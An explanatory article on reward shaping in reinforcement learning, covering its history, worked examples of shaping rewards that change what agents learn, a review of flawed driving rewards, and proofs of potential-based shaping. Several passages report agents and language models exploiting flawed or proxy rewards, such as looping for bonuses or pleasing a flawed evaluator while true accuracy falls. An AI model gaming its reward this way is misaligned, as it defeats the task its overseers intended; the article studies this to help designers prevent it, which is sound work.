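# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: human feedback, declarative knowledge and the risks of hand-designed rewards

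## What is reward shaping, and where does the extra reward come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards during training so that the agent learns faster than it would from the task's own reward alone. The extra reward usually encodes something a person already knows, for instance that the exit of a maze lies to the south-east. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) distinguishes the natural reward of a problem, such as a win in a game or a profit in finance, from the supplemental rewards that a designer adds for progress toward a good solution.

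Even very small tasks show why extra reward is useful. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) uses a grid of 20 × 20 cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves up, down, left or right. It receives a positive reward for reaching the bottom right corner and zero for every other move. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 10,000 steps.

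The shortest route takes 38 moves, and an agent that moves at random has roughly a one in two trillion chance of taking a route that short from the start. If bumping into a wall leaves the agent in place, it needs about 3,100 moves on average to reach the goal by any route. Random movement can therefore find the goal in a grid this small, but slowly. On a 100 × 100 grid the average rises to about 119,000 moves, and with the same cut-off most episodes would end with no reward. A task reward that is zero almost everywhere, like this one, is called a sparse reward.

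Researchers still use tasks of this kind. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on 9 × 9 grids from MiniGrid, a collection of small navigation tasks, with a limit of 324 steps. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 minus a deduction for time, so an agent that gets there in 20 steps receives about 0.94. In one version, a strip of lava with a single gap crosses the grid. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of zero, so an agent moving at random is even less likely to receive any reward.

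Some tasks take far longer to learn. Suppose a corridor has 20 doors in a row, each with two handles, and the wrong handle sends the agent back to the start. Guessing takes about two million tries on average, and each further door doubles the number. Earlier work had concluded that an agent with no prior information needs at least exponential time on goal-reaching tasks unless its learning method is augmented. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that such tasks become tractable with a much simpler change, either penalizing the agent for every action or starting its estimates at different values. With the penalty, an action the agent has already tried looks worse than one it hasn't, so the agent spreads out instead of drifting back and forth. The penalty changes only the numbers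 in the reward function, so the goal stays the same, but learning takes far less time.

Even when an agent reaches the goal by luck after 3,100 moves, a single reward at the end doesn't identify the few moves that mattered. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, which Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls perhaps the biggest challenge in the field. Laud argues that shaping helps because a reward close to the action makes credit easy to assign.

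### The vocabulary of the problem

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T (the chance of each next state after an action), a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the best choice depends only on the current state, however the agent got there. In practice, agents often observe only part of the state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents, for example, see only a window of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around themselves.

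A corridor of four cells, with the exit at cell 4, illustrates the remaining terms. The agent moves left or right, and a move left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. The agent earns a reward of 1 for entering the exit, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "flip a coin".

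The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, walking straight from cell 1 to the exit takes three moves and gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Stepping back and forth once on the way adds two moves and lowers the return to about 0.66, so discounting favors shorter routes.

The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Under "always go right", cells 1, 2 and 3 have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Under the coin-flipping policy, the same cells have values of about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74.

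The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. For the coin-flipper in cell 2, going right is worth 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.66, and going left is worth 0.9 × 0.43, or about 0.39.

The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much higher the expected return is when the agent takes that action in state s than when it follows its policy from there. In cell 2, the advantage is about +0.14 for going right and −0.14 for going left. An agent improves its policy by shifting toward actions with a positive advantage. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

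Suppose an agent with a sparse reward starts with all its estimates at zero. Until it first reaches the exit, every estimated action value and advantage stays at zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer right to left.

### Adding to the reward, or replacing it

In reward shaping, the designer keeps the task reward R, adds a shaping reward F, and trains the agent on the sum R + F. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. Shaping differs from setting a new task because the agent's performance is still measured by R alone, as formulated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026).

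In the corridor, suppose F adds 0.1 for every move to the right. The agent now gets a reward on its first correct step, before it reaches the exit. During training, walking straight out from cell 1 is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.81 × 1.1, or about 1.08. When we evaluate the agent, the same walk is still worth 0.81.

In reward replacement, unlike reward shaping, the agent trains on a learned or written reward instead of R. Both methods can start from the same data. TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, turns a human trainer's reactions into a reward. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) describes how the system fits a regression model to the reactions to predict what the trainer would think of an action. If an agent learns from those predictions alone, that is replacement. Knox and Stone later proposed eight ways of combining the predictions with an MDP's own reward,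 and a combination that adds them to R is shaping.

The distinction matters because the best-known guarantees in this field are about two tasks, one with F and one without, and there is no such pair to compare if R has dropped out of training. Bahrpeyma therefore restricts claims about preserving the best policy to additive shaping, and classes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on people's judgements, as replacement when the learned reward is used instead of the task reward. In such cases there may be no separately written R, only a human judgement or an outside test to compare the result with. Two related techniques also fall outside the definition. One spreads a final score over the steps that led to it, and the other steers the agent's choice of actions directly without changing the reward.

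The literature uses the term more loosely than this. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, counts human feedback as "reward shaping" even where it completely replaces the environment's reward. In *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) define shaping more narrowly, as a change that improves learning without altering the optimal policy. That definition assumes the optimal policy stays the same, which a designer needs to check. Harutyunyan and colleagues call any sum R + F shaping, safe or not. Their convention is more useful because it leaves open whether a particular bonus does harm.

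### From pigeons to robots

The word "shaping" comes from operant conditioning, the study of how animals learn from the consequences of what they do. Waiting for a rat to press a lever by accident can take a long time, so a trainer rewards it for approaching the lever, then for touching it, and so on.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner first shaped an animal's behavior by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl with a small wooden ball on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. Papers on reinforcement learning tend to credit him with discovering shaping on rats, but according to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), the lever-pressing experiments in Skinner's 1938 book involved no shaping by hand, because the apparatus delivered all the consequences. In 1937 Skinner had written as though he had shaped a rat by hand, but some forty years later he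 admitted that he had only been sure it could work. The term "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in his article "How to Teach Animals".

LOOK magazine then challenged Skinner to prove his point by training a Dalmatian called Agnes to run up a wall. Skinner put horizontal stripes on the wall and rewarded Agnes with meat when she reached the required height, which he kept raising. According to Peterson, she was "running up the wall" within twenty minutes. Because the required height kept rising, Agnes could not keep earning meat for reaching the lowest stripe. Many shaping rewards in software lack this rising standard, so an agent given a fixed bonus for an early step can keep collecting it for as long as the episode lasts.

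Robotics researchers took up the idea in the 1990s, when learning on physical robots was slow. In their 1994 article *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti used reinforcement learning to "shape" simulated and real robots toward a behaviour chosen in advance. Their 1998 book of the same name traced the term to the incremental training of animals. Harutyunyan and colleagues summarise the method as translating an expert's instructions into reward while the robot carried out its task.

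Mataric approached the problem through the design of the reward function, first in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994). A later summary, *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), describes four wheeled robots that had to learn to gather pucks and bring them home. Each robot had four yes-or-no inputs: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was in the way, and whether it was night. From these it had to learn when to avoid, disperse, search, go home or rest. Although there were only 16 situations and five behaviours, noise and the other robots made it impossible to explore them all quickly and evenly.

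Mataric compared three kinds of reward over twenty trials. The first was given only when a robot dropped a puck at home. The second gave separate rewards for several goals. The third added "progress estimators", functions that reward or penalise measurable progress toward a particular goal before the robot reaches it. Mataric argued that the estimators speed up learning, make the learner less sensitive to occasional errors, and reduce the chance that a robot is rewarded for inappropriate behaviour that happened to end well. Mataric concluded that domain knowledge in the reward makes learning possible in such settings and accelerates it. This work is a borderline case of shaping under the strict definition, because the robots learned from the sum of all these signals, with no separate task reward to measure them against. Mataric instead scored them by how much of a correct, hand-written policy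 they had learned.

### Who or what supplies the extra reward

In all of these cases, a person had to turn their knowledge of the task into numbers. There are now several ways to do that, and they require quite different things from the person.

The oldest source of extra reward is a formula written by a designer, such as a bonus for each step toward the goal or, for a robot arm, a score based on its distance to the object. *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018) treats this as work for technically skilled people and notes that such methods often take extensive engineering to use.

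Giving evaluative feedback takes less technical skill but more attention, because a person has to watch the agent and praise or criticise what it has just done. TAMER, for example, treats the trainer's reaction to an action as −1, 0 or +1.

A preference-based reward model is a reward function fitted to many choices people have made between two behaviours or two answers. It commonly gives one score to a whole answer, so it can be as coarse as the sparse rewards that shaping is meant to improve on.

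Declarative knowledge consists of facts, rules, plans and task descriptions that someone can state without watching the agent, such as the rule that it must fetch the key before it tries the door. One way to use this knowledge is to build a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks which stage of the task the agent has reached and sets the reward for that stage.

The newest source of extra reward is another AI model. Language models can write the reward as program code and revise it based on training results. Models that handle both images and text can compare recorded attempts and provide the preferences that a person would otherwise give.

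Bahrpeyma's survey also covers bonuses that come from the agent's own experience, such as extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. These bonuses need no outside knowledge of the task, but they raise the same difficulties as other shaping rewards because they are also added to R.

Whatever its source, a shaping reward F must leave the task's best policy unchanged and make the task easier to learn. In the four-cell corridor, whether F meets the first condition depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 0.1 for each move to the right, the best policy is still to leave. With a bonus of 0.3, leaving from cell 3 yields 1.3, while stepping back to cell 2 and forward again forever yields about 1.42, so the best policy under R + F never reaches the exit. The best-known example of this failure is a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. It led Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in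 *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, to identify a family of shaping rewards, built from a potential function over states, that never changes the best policy. Bahrpeyma finds that theory offers much less on whether the shaped task is easier to learn.

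## How does a badly designed shaping reward change what an agent learns?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

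The bicycle earns reward on the half of each circle where it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing on the half where it gets further away. If the goal is far off, a lap with a radius of 20 metres earns the reward for about 40 metres of progress and leaves the bicycle where it started. The agent had found a good solution to the problem as specified, which was no longer the problem its designers intended.

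Goals are rare in soccer, so a designer may add a reward for touching the ball. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), describe an agent that "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same example as a possibility. Neither source gives measurements, so the example is more an illustration than evidence.

### When a loop pays

Toryn Klassen's 2016 presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* uses a chain of four states with a goal at the end. Every move between states has a reward of −1, the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. The designer then adds 3 to the reward for every forward move between states. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so a step forward followed by a step back gives a net reward of +1.

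| Behaviour from the first state | Task reward R | Shaped reward R + F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 |
| One step forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 |
| 100 such loops, then to the goal | −103 | 206 |
| Loops for ever | falls without limit | grows without limit |

The agent can always earn another point by looping once more before it goes to the goal, so its best policy under R + F is never to finish. A larger reward at the goal wouldn't change this.

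As in the four-cell corridor, the size of the bonus matters. Each loop loses 2 in task reward, so without discounting, any bonus above 2 makes the agent prefer to loop. Discounting raises this threshold because looping delays the 100 points. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 4, so a bonus of 3 does no harm. With γ = 0.999 it is about 2.2, and the same bonus makes the agent loop. A designer who changes γ for an unrelated reason can push the threshold below the bonus without noticing. A potential function fixes the problem in the chain by subtracting 3 for each step back.

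Khabibullaev and Dandekar proved a more general result about bonuses that reward any increase in a progress score but do not penalise decreases. When an agent returns to where it started, the increases and decreases cancel, so the increases alone add up to half of all the movement in the score. The agent therefore earns a positive bonus from any loop on which the score changes. In their grid, going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to about 0.118. Repeating this forever with γ = 0.99 gives a discounted return of about 2.0, while the task reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. None of the 20 agents they trained with this bonus learned its task.

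### Rewards and penalties for every step

A bonus that does not depend on progress can also do harm. Suppose an agent gets 0.1 for every step and 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Never reaching the goal gives a discounted return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. Reaching it on the twentieth step gives about 2.6, so the agent gets a higher return by avoiding the goal. Any bonus above about 0.01 per step has this effect.

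Adding the same constant to the reward at every step can bias what an agent learns, because the agent stops collecting it when an episode ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias when the rewards per step are positive and termination bias when they are negative. If episodes never ended, the constant would make no difference, because every policy would collect it equally.

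Termination bias occurs when a penalty for each step makes an agent prefer to fail early. In a grid with lava, a goal reward of 1, a penalty of 0.1 per step and no discounting, a 20-step walk to the goal earns 1 − 2 = −1. An agent that ends the episode by stepping into the lava on its third move gets −0.3, which is better. The penalty per action that Koenig and Simmons analysed is safe when reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns of this bias in tasks that can end in several ways.

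A bias of this kind can also make a learning method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a test with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A method that wrongly assigns a negative reward to every state will do well on the −1 version, where ending the episode early is correct, and badly on the +1 version. Someone who ran only the −1 version would conclude that the method worked.

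Rewards for simulated walking robots often include a "survival bonus" for each time step on which the robot hasn't fallen, and a bonus that is too small or too large can teach the wrong behavior. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker, and tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus the robot tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it stood still.

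In the standard humanoid task, a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns a bonus of 5,000 points, less a small penalty for the effort of staying upright, according to *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018). The search method in that work kept finding policies that stood still until the researchers removed the bonus during training. They suspected that the bonus had helped other methods, whose random actions keep the robot moving anyway. Whether a bonus does harm can therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

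A per-step bonus can accidentally become a penalty. *PhySA* (2026) moved a reward from one simulated humanoid to a shorter robot, the Unitree G1. The bonus required a height of at least 1.1 metres, but the G1 is 0.793 metres tall, so it never earned the bonus and lost 10 points on every step. Scaling the threshold to the robot's height made the bonus apply on 94.1% of steps. The paper's method still brought no significant improvement on the G1, so the faulty threshold explains the broken training but probably not the whole disappointing result.

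### Extra terms that outweigh the task

Many designers combine several reward terms into a weighted sum, and the weights are hard to choose. Parr gives another version of the bicycle problem, in which the agent earns a reward for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the accumulated balancing rewards can exceed the reward for arriving, and the agent again goes in circles. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the humanoid's survival coefficient from 5.0 to 2.0 because the survival term dominated every other term.

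Andre and Teller, in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, found a way around the weighting problem in simulated soccer. They evolved programs instead of using reinforcement learning, but faced the same difficulty that a beginner almost never scores. Their scoring rule gave at most a thousandth of a point for getting near the ball, a hundredth for kicking it and a tenth for keeping it in the opponent's half. Each item outweighed all the lesser ones combined, and goals and results counted most. Once a team could score, extra kicking made little difference. This works because each small term has a ceiling for the whole game, so it can't keep adding up as an unlimited reward of a hundredth of a point per touch would.

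The same mistake occurs in training language models. Developers often reward a model for a correct answer and add a small bonus for proper formatting. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search system, at first received the format bonus whether or not its answer was correct. Its format score rose steadily, while correctness fluctuated without improving. When it received the bonus only for correct answers, both scores rose.

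*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports a milder case. One reward combined F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, with a floor of 0.1 for good format. In one set of runs, it produced the highest peak training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exactly correct answers, 20.5%. A reward for exact matches alone peaked at 0.216, with 21.6% correct. The difference in accuracy is too small to prove that the format floor reduced it, but the runs show that a training reward can be two-thirds higher without any gain in correct answers.

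Restricting an extra reward term sometimes works better than dropping it. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model judges long answers and can use tools to check them. The model searched too much when the researchers rewarded tool use regardless of the final verdict, and too little when they rewarded only the verdict. They settled on rewarding tool use only when the verdict was correct.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) applies a similar idea to long-winded answers. Simply adding a length penalty to the task reward lets a model make up for lost accuracy by being brief. Multiplying the task reward by a length factor prevents this, because a wrong answer scores zero at any length. Such conditions still change the task somewhat, since the model gets more reward for some correct answers than for others.

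### Distances that ignore walls

How well a progress bonus works depends on how it measures progress. Straight-line distance is easy to calculate and works well in an open field. But suppose an agent stands against a wall with the goal two cells away on the other side, and the only gap is five cells along. The shortest route takes 12 moves: five along the wall, two through the gap and five back. During the first five moves, the straight-line distance grows from 2 to about 5.4. A reward based on that distance penalizes the agent for each of these correct moves, and a one-sided bonus gives it nothing for them.

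*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) recommends measuring distance by the number of actions the agent needs to reach the goal. That measure would fall from 12 to 0 along the correct route. However, someone has to know the map or the agent has to learn the distances, and the designer may have turned to shaping because the route was unknown.

### What published driving rewards looked like

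In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for mistakes like these in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They devised eight checks and studied ten of the publications closely, largely by writing to the researchers. The numbers below vary because not every publication gave enough information for every check.

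| Problem | Publications assessed | Publications with the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward includes shaping | 19 | 13, and arguably 2 more |
| A crash halfway scores higher than staying parked | 9 | 7 |
| Reward accepts more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would cause | 9 | 9 |
| Designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 | 8 |
| Publication leaves out part of the task description | 10 | 9 |

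The shaping terms included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, and steering straight. One publication penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from someone behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied ten rewards closely, and eight of them were shaped. None of those eight publications separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using it. One of the two, on a racing game, noted that its cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

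In the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. In seven of nine cases, the rewards for half the journey, minus the crash penalty, exceeded the total reward for staying parked.

The third check is to calculate how often a car can crash before staying parked scores higher than driving. Suppose a successful trip earns 100, a crash halfway earns −50 and staying parked earns 0. Driving then breaks even when one trip in three succeeds, which for 10-kilometre trips means one crash every 10 kilometres. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for all nine reward functions and compared the results with estimated crash rates for American drivers. Even under the strictest function, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One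 of the nine functions was for the racing game, which shouldn't be held to road standards.

Knox and colleagues offer two answers to the objection that a realistic crash penalty would teach an unskilled agent never to drive. Designers can start with a better policy, or they can begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The second option is also a form of shaping, but it is temporary and explicit.

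The review covers a small sample and relies on some judgement about what counts as shaping. The crash comparisons also test whole reward functions, so the failures can't all be attributed to shaping. They are still hard to dismiss, because a few lines of arithmetic before training could have revealed them. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers on autonomous driving paid too little attention to reward design.

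### Why more training makes the bias worse

More experience usually corrects an agent's mistakes by making its estimates more accurate. With a biased shaping reward F, it makes them more accurate for the shaped reward, R + F, instead of the original reward, R. Wiewiora explained in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that arbitrary shaping rewards can make the learner converge on a policy that is best for the shaped reward but not for the original task.

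The bias may not be visible at first. An agent learning to ride a bicycle has to keep it upright whether it ends up circling or riding to the goal, so early learning helps with both. Once the agent has made the improvements that raise both the task reward R and the shaping bonus F, some of the remaining ways to increase R + F give up task reward for more bonus. Knox and colleagues point out that a designer may see faster learning and not realise that the shaping has lowered the best performance the agent can reach.

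Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this pattern with nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one. This is strictly reward replacement rather than shaping, but an agent trained on R + F faces the same problem if F is biased. In the Atari game Riverraid, the flawed reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. More training at first raised both the flawed and true scores, then lowered the true score.

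Larger models had a similar effect. In a traffic simulation, the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars, and the true reward depended on commuting time. Smaller models learned to merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped the merging car altogether. This let the many cars already on the highway go faster but left the merging car's passengers stuck. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. It did not fall in the other four cases, so a flawed reward does not always lead to harm.

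Language models show the same rise and fall. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers trained a model against a flawed evaluator and checked its answers with a reliable one. The true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12, while the flawed evaluator's pass rate climbed to 0.86. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which used lists of grading criteria, the true score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the score from the training criteria rose to 72%. In a run described in Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

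According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation also pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in a learned evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable. A fixed formula such as the +3 bonus doesn't get less accurate in this way, but the agent gets better at exploiting it.

A reward that looks sound after a short run may therefore fail in a longer one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this by training agents on repaired rewards for more steps than the repair process had used. Performance held up in traffic control and improved in a pandemic simulation, but it deteriorated in blood glucose control. The researchers recommend training for the same number of steps as during the repair, but Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically tune a reward by trial and error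 on short runs, then train the final agent for longer.

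## Which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A progress bonus goes wrong when the agent can step back and earn it again. The remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* is to charge the agent for stepping back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. The shaping reward for a move from s to s' is the discounted change in potential:

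F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential-based reward shaping (PBRS). The theorem is that if F has this form, a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R alone. The estimates in Φ can be poor, and the designer doesn't have to know the transition probabilities or the task reward. (Terminal states, and potentials that change during training, require some extra care.)

The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. A set of 2025 course notes, also titled *Reward Shaping*, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

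### Repairing the four-state chain

In the undiscounted four-state chain, a bonus of 3 for each forward move let the agent keep gaining reward by moving back and forth forever. Suppose the designer instead gives the four states potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal a potential of 0.

A forward move between states raises the potential by 3, so it earns −1 + 3 = 2, as it did with the bonus. A backward move lowers the potential by 3 and now earns −1 − 3 = −4. The move into the goal leaves the potential unchanged and still earns 100. One step forward and one step back therefore earn −2 in total, the same as in the original task.

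| Behaviour from the first state | Task reward R | R plus 3 per forward move | R plus potential-based F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 100 such loops, then to the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

Every route to the goal earns 9 more in total than it does under R, because the potential rises from −9 to 0 whichever route the agent takes. Klassen's presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 at the goal. Without discounting, these produce the same rewards, because the shaping reward depends only on the difference in potential between successive states.

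### First proof: adding up the shaping rewards

The chain's constant shift of 9 is an instance of a general pattern. Suppose an agent visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its first shaping reward is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). Its second, discounted by γ, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). When we add the two, the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, so after T moves the total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The shaped return then differs from the task return only by −Φ(s₀), and the policy doesn't affect the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022, *Calculus on MDPs*). The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move a weight between two heights doesn't depend on the path.

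We can check this with discounting in the four-cell corridor, where γ is 0.9. Let the potentials be −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3 for cells 1 to 3, and 0 for the exit. An agent that walks straight out from cell 1 earns shaping rewards of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30, which come to 0.9 after discounting, so its return rises from 0.81 to 1.71. An agent that steps back and forth once on the way also collects exactly 0.9 in discounted shaping rewards, and its return rises from about 0.66 to 1.56.

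Without discounting, a loop earns no shaping reward, which Parr gives as the intuition for the theorem in that case. People often explain the theorem this way, but the explanation isn't quite right with discounting because, as Bahrpeyma points out, a loop can then earn a positive amount. In the corridor, stepping back from cell 3 and forward again earns −0.24 + 0.9 × 0.33, or about 0.06.

An agent that repeats this loop forever collects a total of 0.3, spread over time. An agent that leaves from cell 3 collects the same 0.3 immediately, plus 1 for reaching the exit, for a total of 1.3. With the plain bonus of 0.3 per rightward move, looping was worth 1.42.

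The γ in the shaping formula has to match the γ in the agent's return, but Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out. The shaping reward is then Φ(s') − Φ(s), which equals the correct one plus (1 − γ)Φ(s'). The added term gives the agent extra reward on every step for being in a state with high potential. If a state has a potential of 100 and γ is 0.99, the agent gets an extra 1 for each step it stays there. This brings back the per-step bonus that can make an agent avoid finishing.

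### Second proof: subtracting the potential from the Bellman equation

The other standard proof uses action values and gives a more detailed result. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

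Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s', a') ]

Here E is the average over possible next states s', and the maximum is over next actions a'. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s') and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s')) ]

Moving Φ(s') inside the maximum is legitimate because it is the same number for every next action. The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. So Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the task with reward R + F. For γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, which means that the optimal action values in the shaped task are

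Q'(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. In cell 2 of the corridor, going right has a value of 0.9 and going left 0.73. A potential of −0.6 there raises both values by 0.6, to 1.5 and 1.33.

### Policies that are nearly optimal

The value of any fixed policy is also lower by Φ(s) from each state s, so the policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount in both tasks. This matters because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. If the guarantee covered only optimal policies, an agent could come very close to the best return under R + F and still do badly under R.

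Shaping does not change the size of the shortfall, but it does change the shortfall as a percentage of the best return. In the corridor, stepping back and forth once lowers the return by about 0.15 with or without shaping. That is 19% of the best task return but 9% of the best shaped return. A designer who stops training when the agent is within 10% of the best shaped return would accept this agent, even though its task return is 19% below the best.

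The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that advantages don't change either, since Φ(s) cancels when the state's value is subtracted from the action's value. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) showed that potential-based rewards also preserve the optimality of stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with set probabilities. They also applied the method to soft Q-learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied, and found that the agent could still learn an optimal policy.

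This invariance makes it harder to infer a reward from behaviour, because watching an optimal agent can't show whether its reward is R or R plus a potential-based term. *Inverse RL*, a set of online notes, introduces the 1999 theorem to describe what behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward.

### What "necessary" means

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, and it is easy to overstate. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes the potential form as necessary in the sense that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Put more fully, if F doesn't have the potential form, then there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which adding F changes the best policy. F may still be harmless in the task the designer actually has. (Multiplying the whole reward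 by a positive number is always safe too, but that changes its scale and doesn't add a fixed F.)

The bonus of 0.1 for each rightward move in the corridor is an example. Jenner and colleagues' work gives a quick way to check whether a potential function could produce it. Under any potential function, two routes with the same start, end and length must earn the same discounted shaping reward. Starting in cell 2, a step right and back earns 0.1 under the bonus, while a step left and back earns 0.09, so no potential function could produce the bonus.

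The bonus is nevertheless harmless if the exit reward is large enough. With an exit reward of 1, leaving from cell 3 is worth 1.1 and looping forever is worth about 0.47. With an exit reward of only 0.3, leaving would be worth 0.4, so the agent would do better to loop.

The 1999 converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so any state might follow any other. But someone designing a reward for a grid usually knows that the agent can't jump across it, even if they don't know where the walls are. In principle, this knowledge could have made other kinds of shaping safe.

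Jenner and colleagues proved that knowing which transitions are possible often doesn't make other kinds of additive shaping safe. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are impossible, and that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. Potential-based shaping with bounded potentials is then still the only additive form that is safe for every task these assumptions allow. The corridor meets these conditions even if the designer has a complete map of it. Knowing the map therefore doesn't make the 0.1 bonus safe for every possible reward, and the designer also has to know something about R to tell whether the bonus is safe.

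When the transitions and the task reward are both fixed, many more shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes all of them. The designer can choose any new set of state values, then adjust the rewards in any way that fits those values and keeps the same actions optimal. In practice, the penalty for a wrong action can be any size. But the designer has to know which actions are wrong, which is most of what the agent is supposed to learn.

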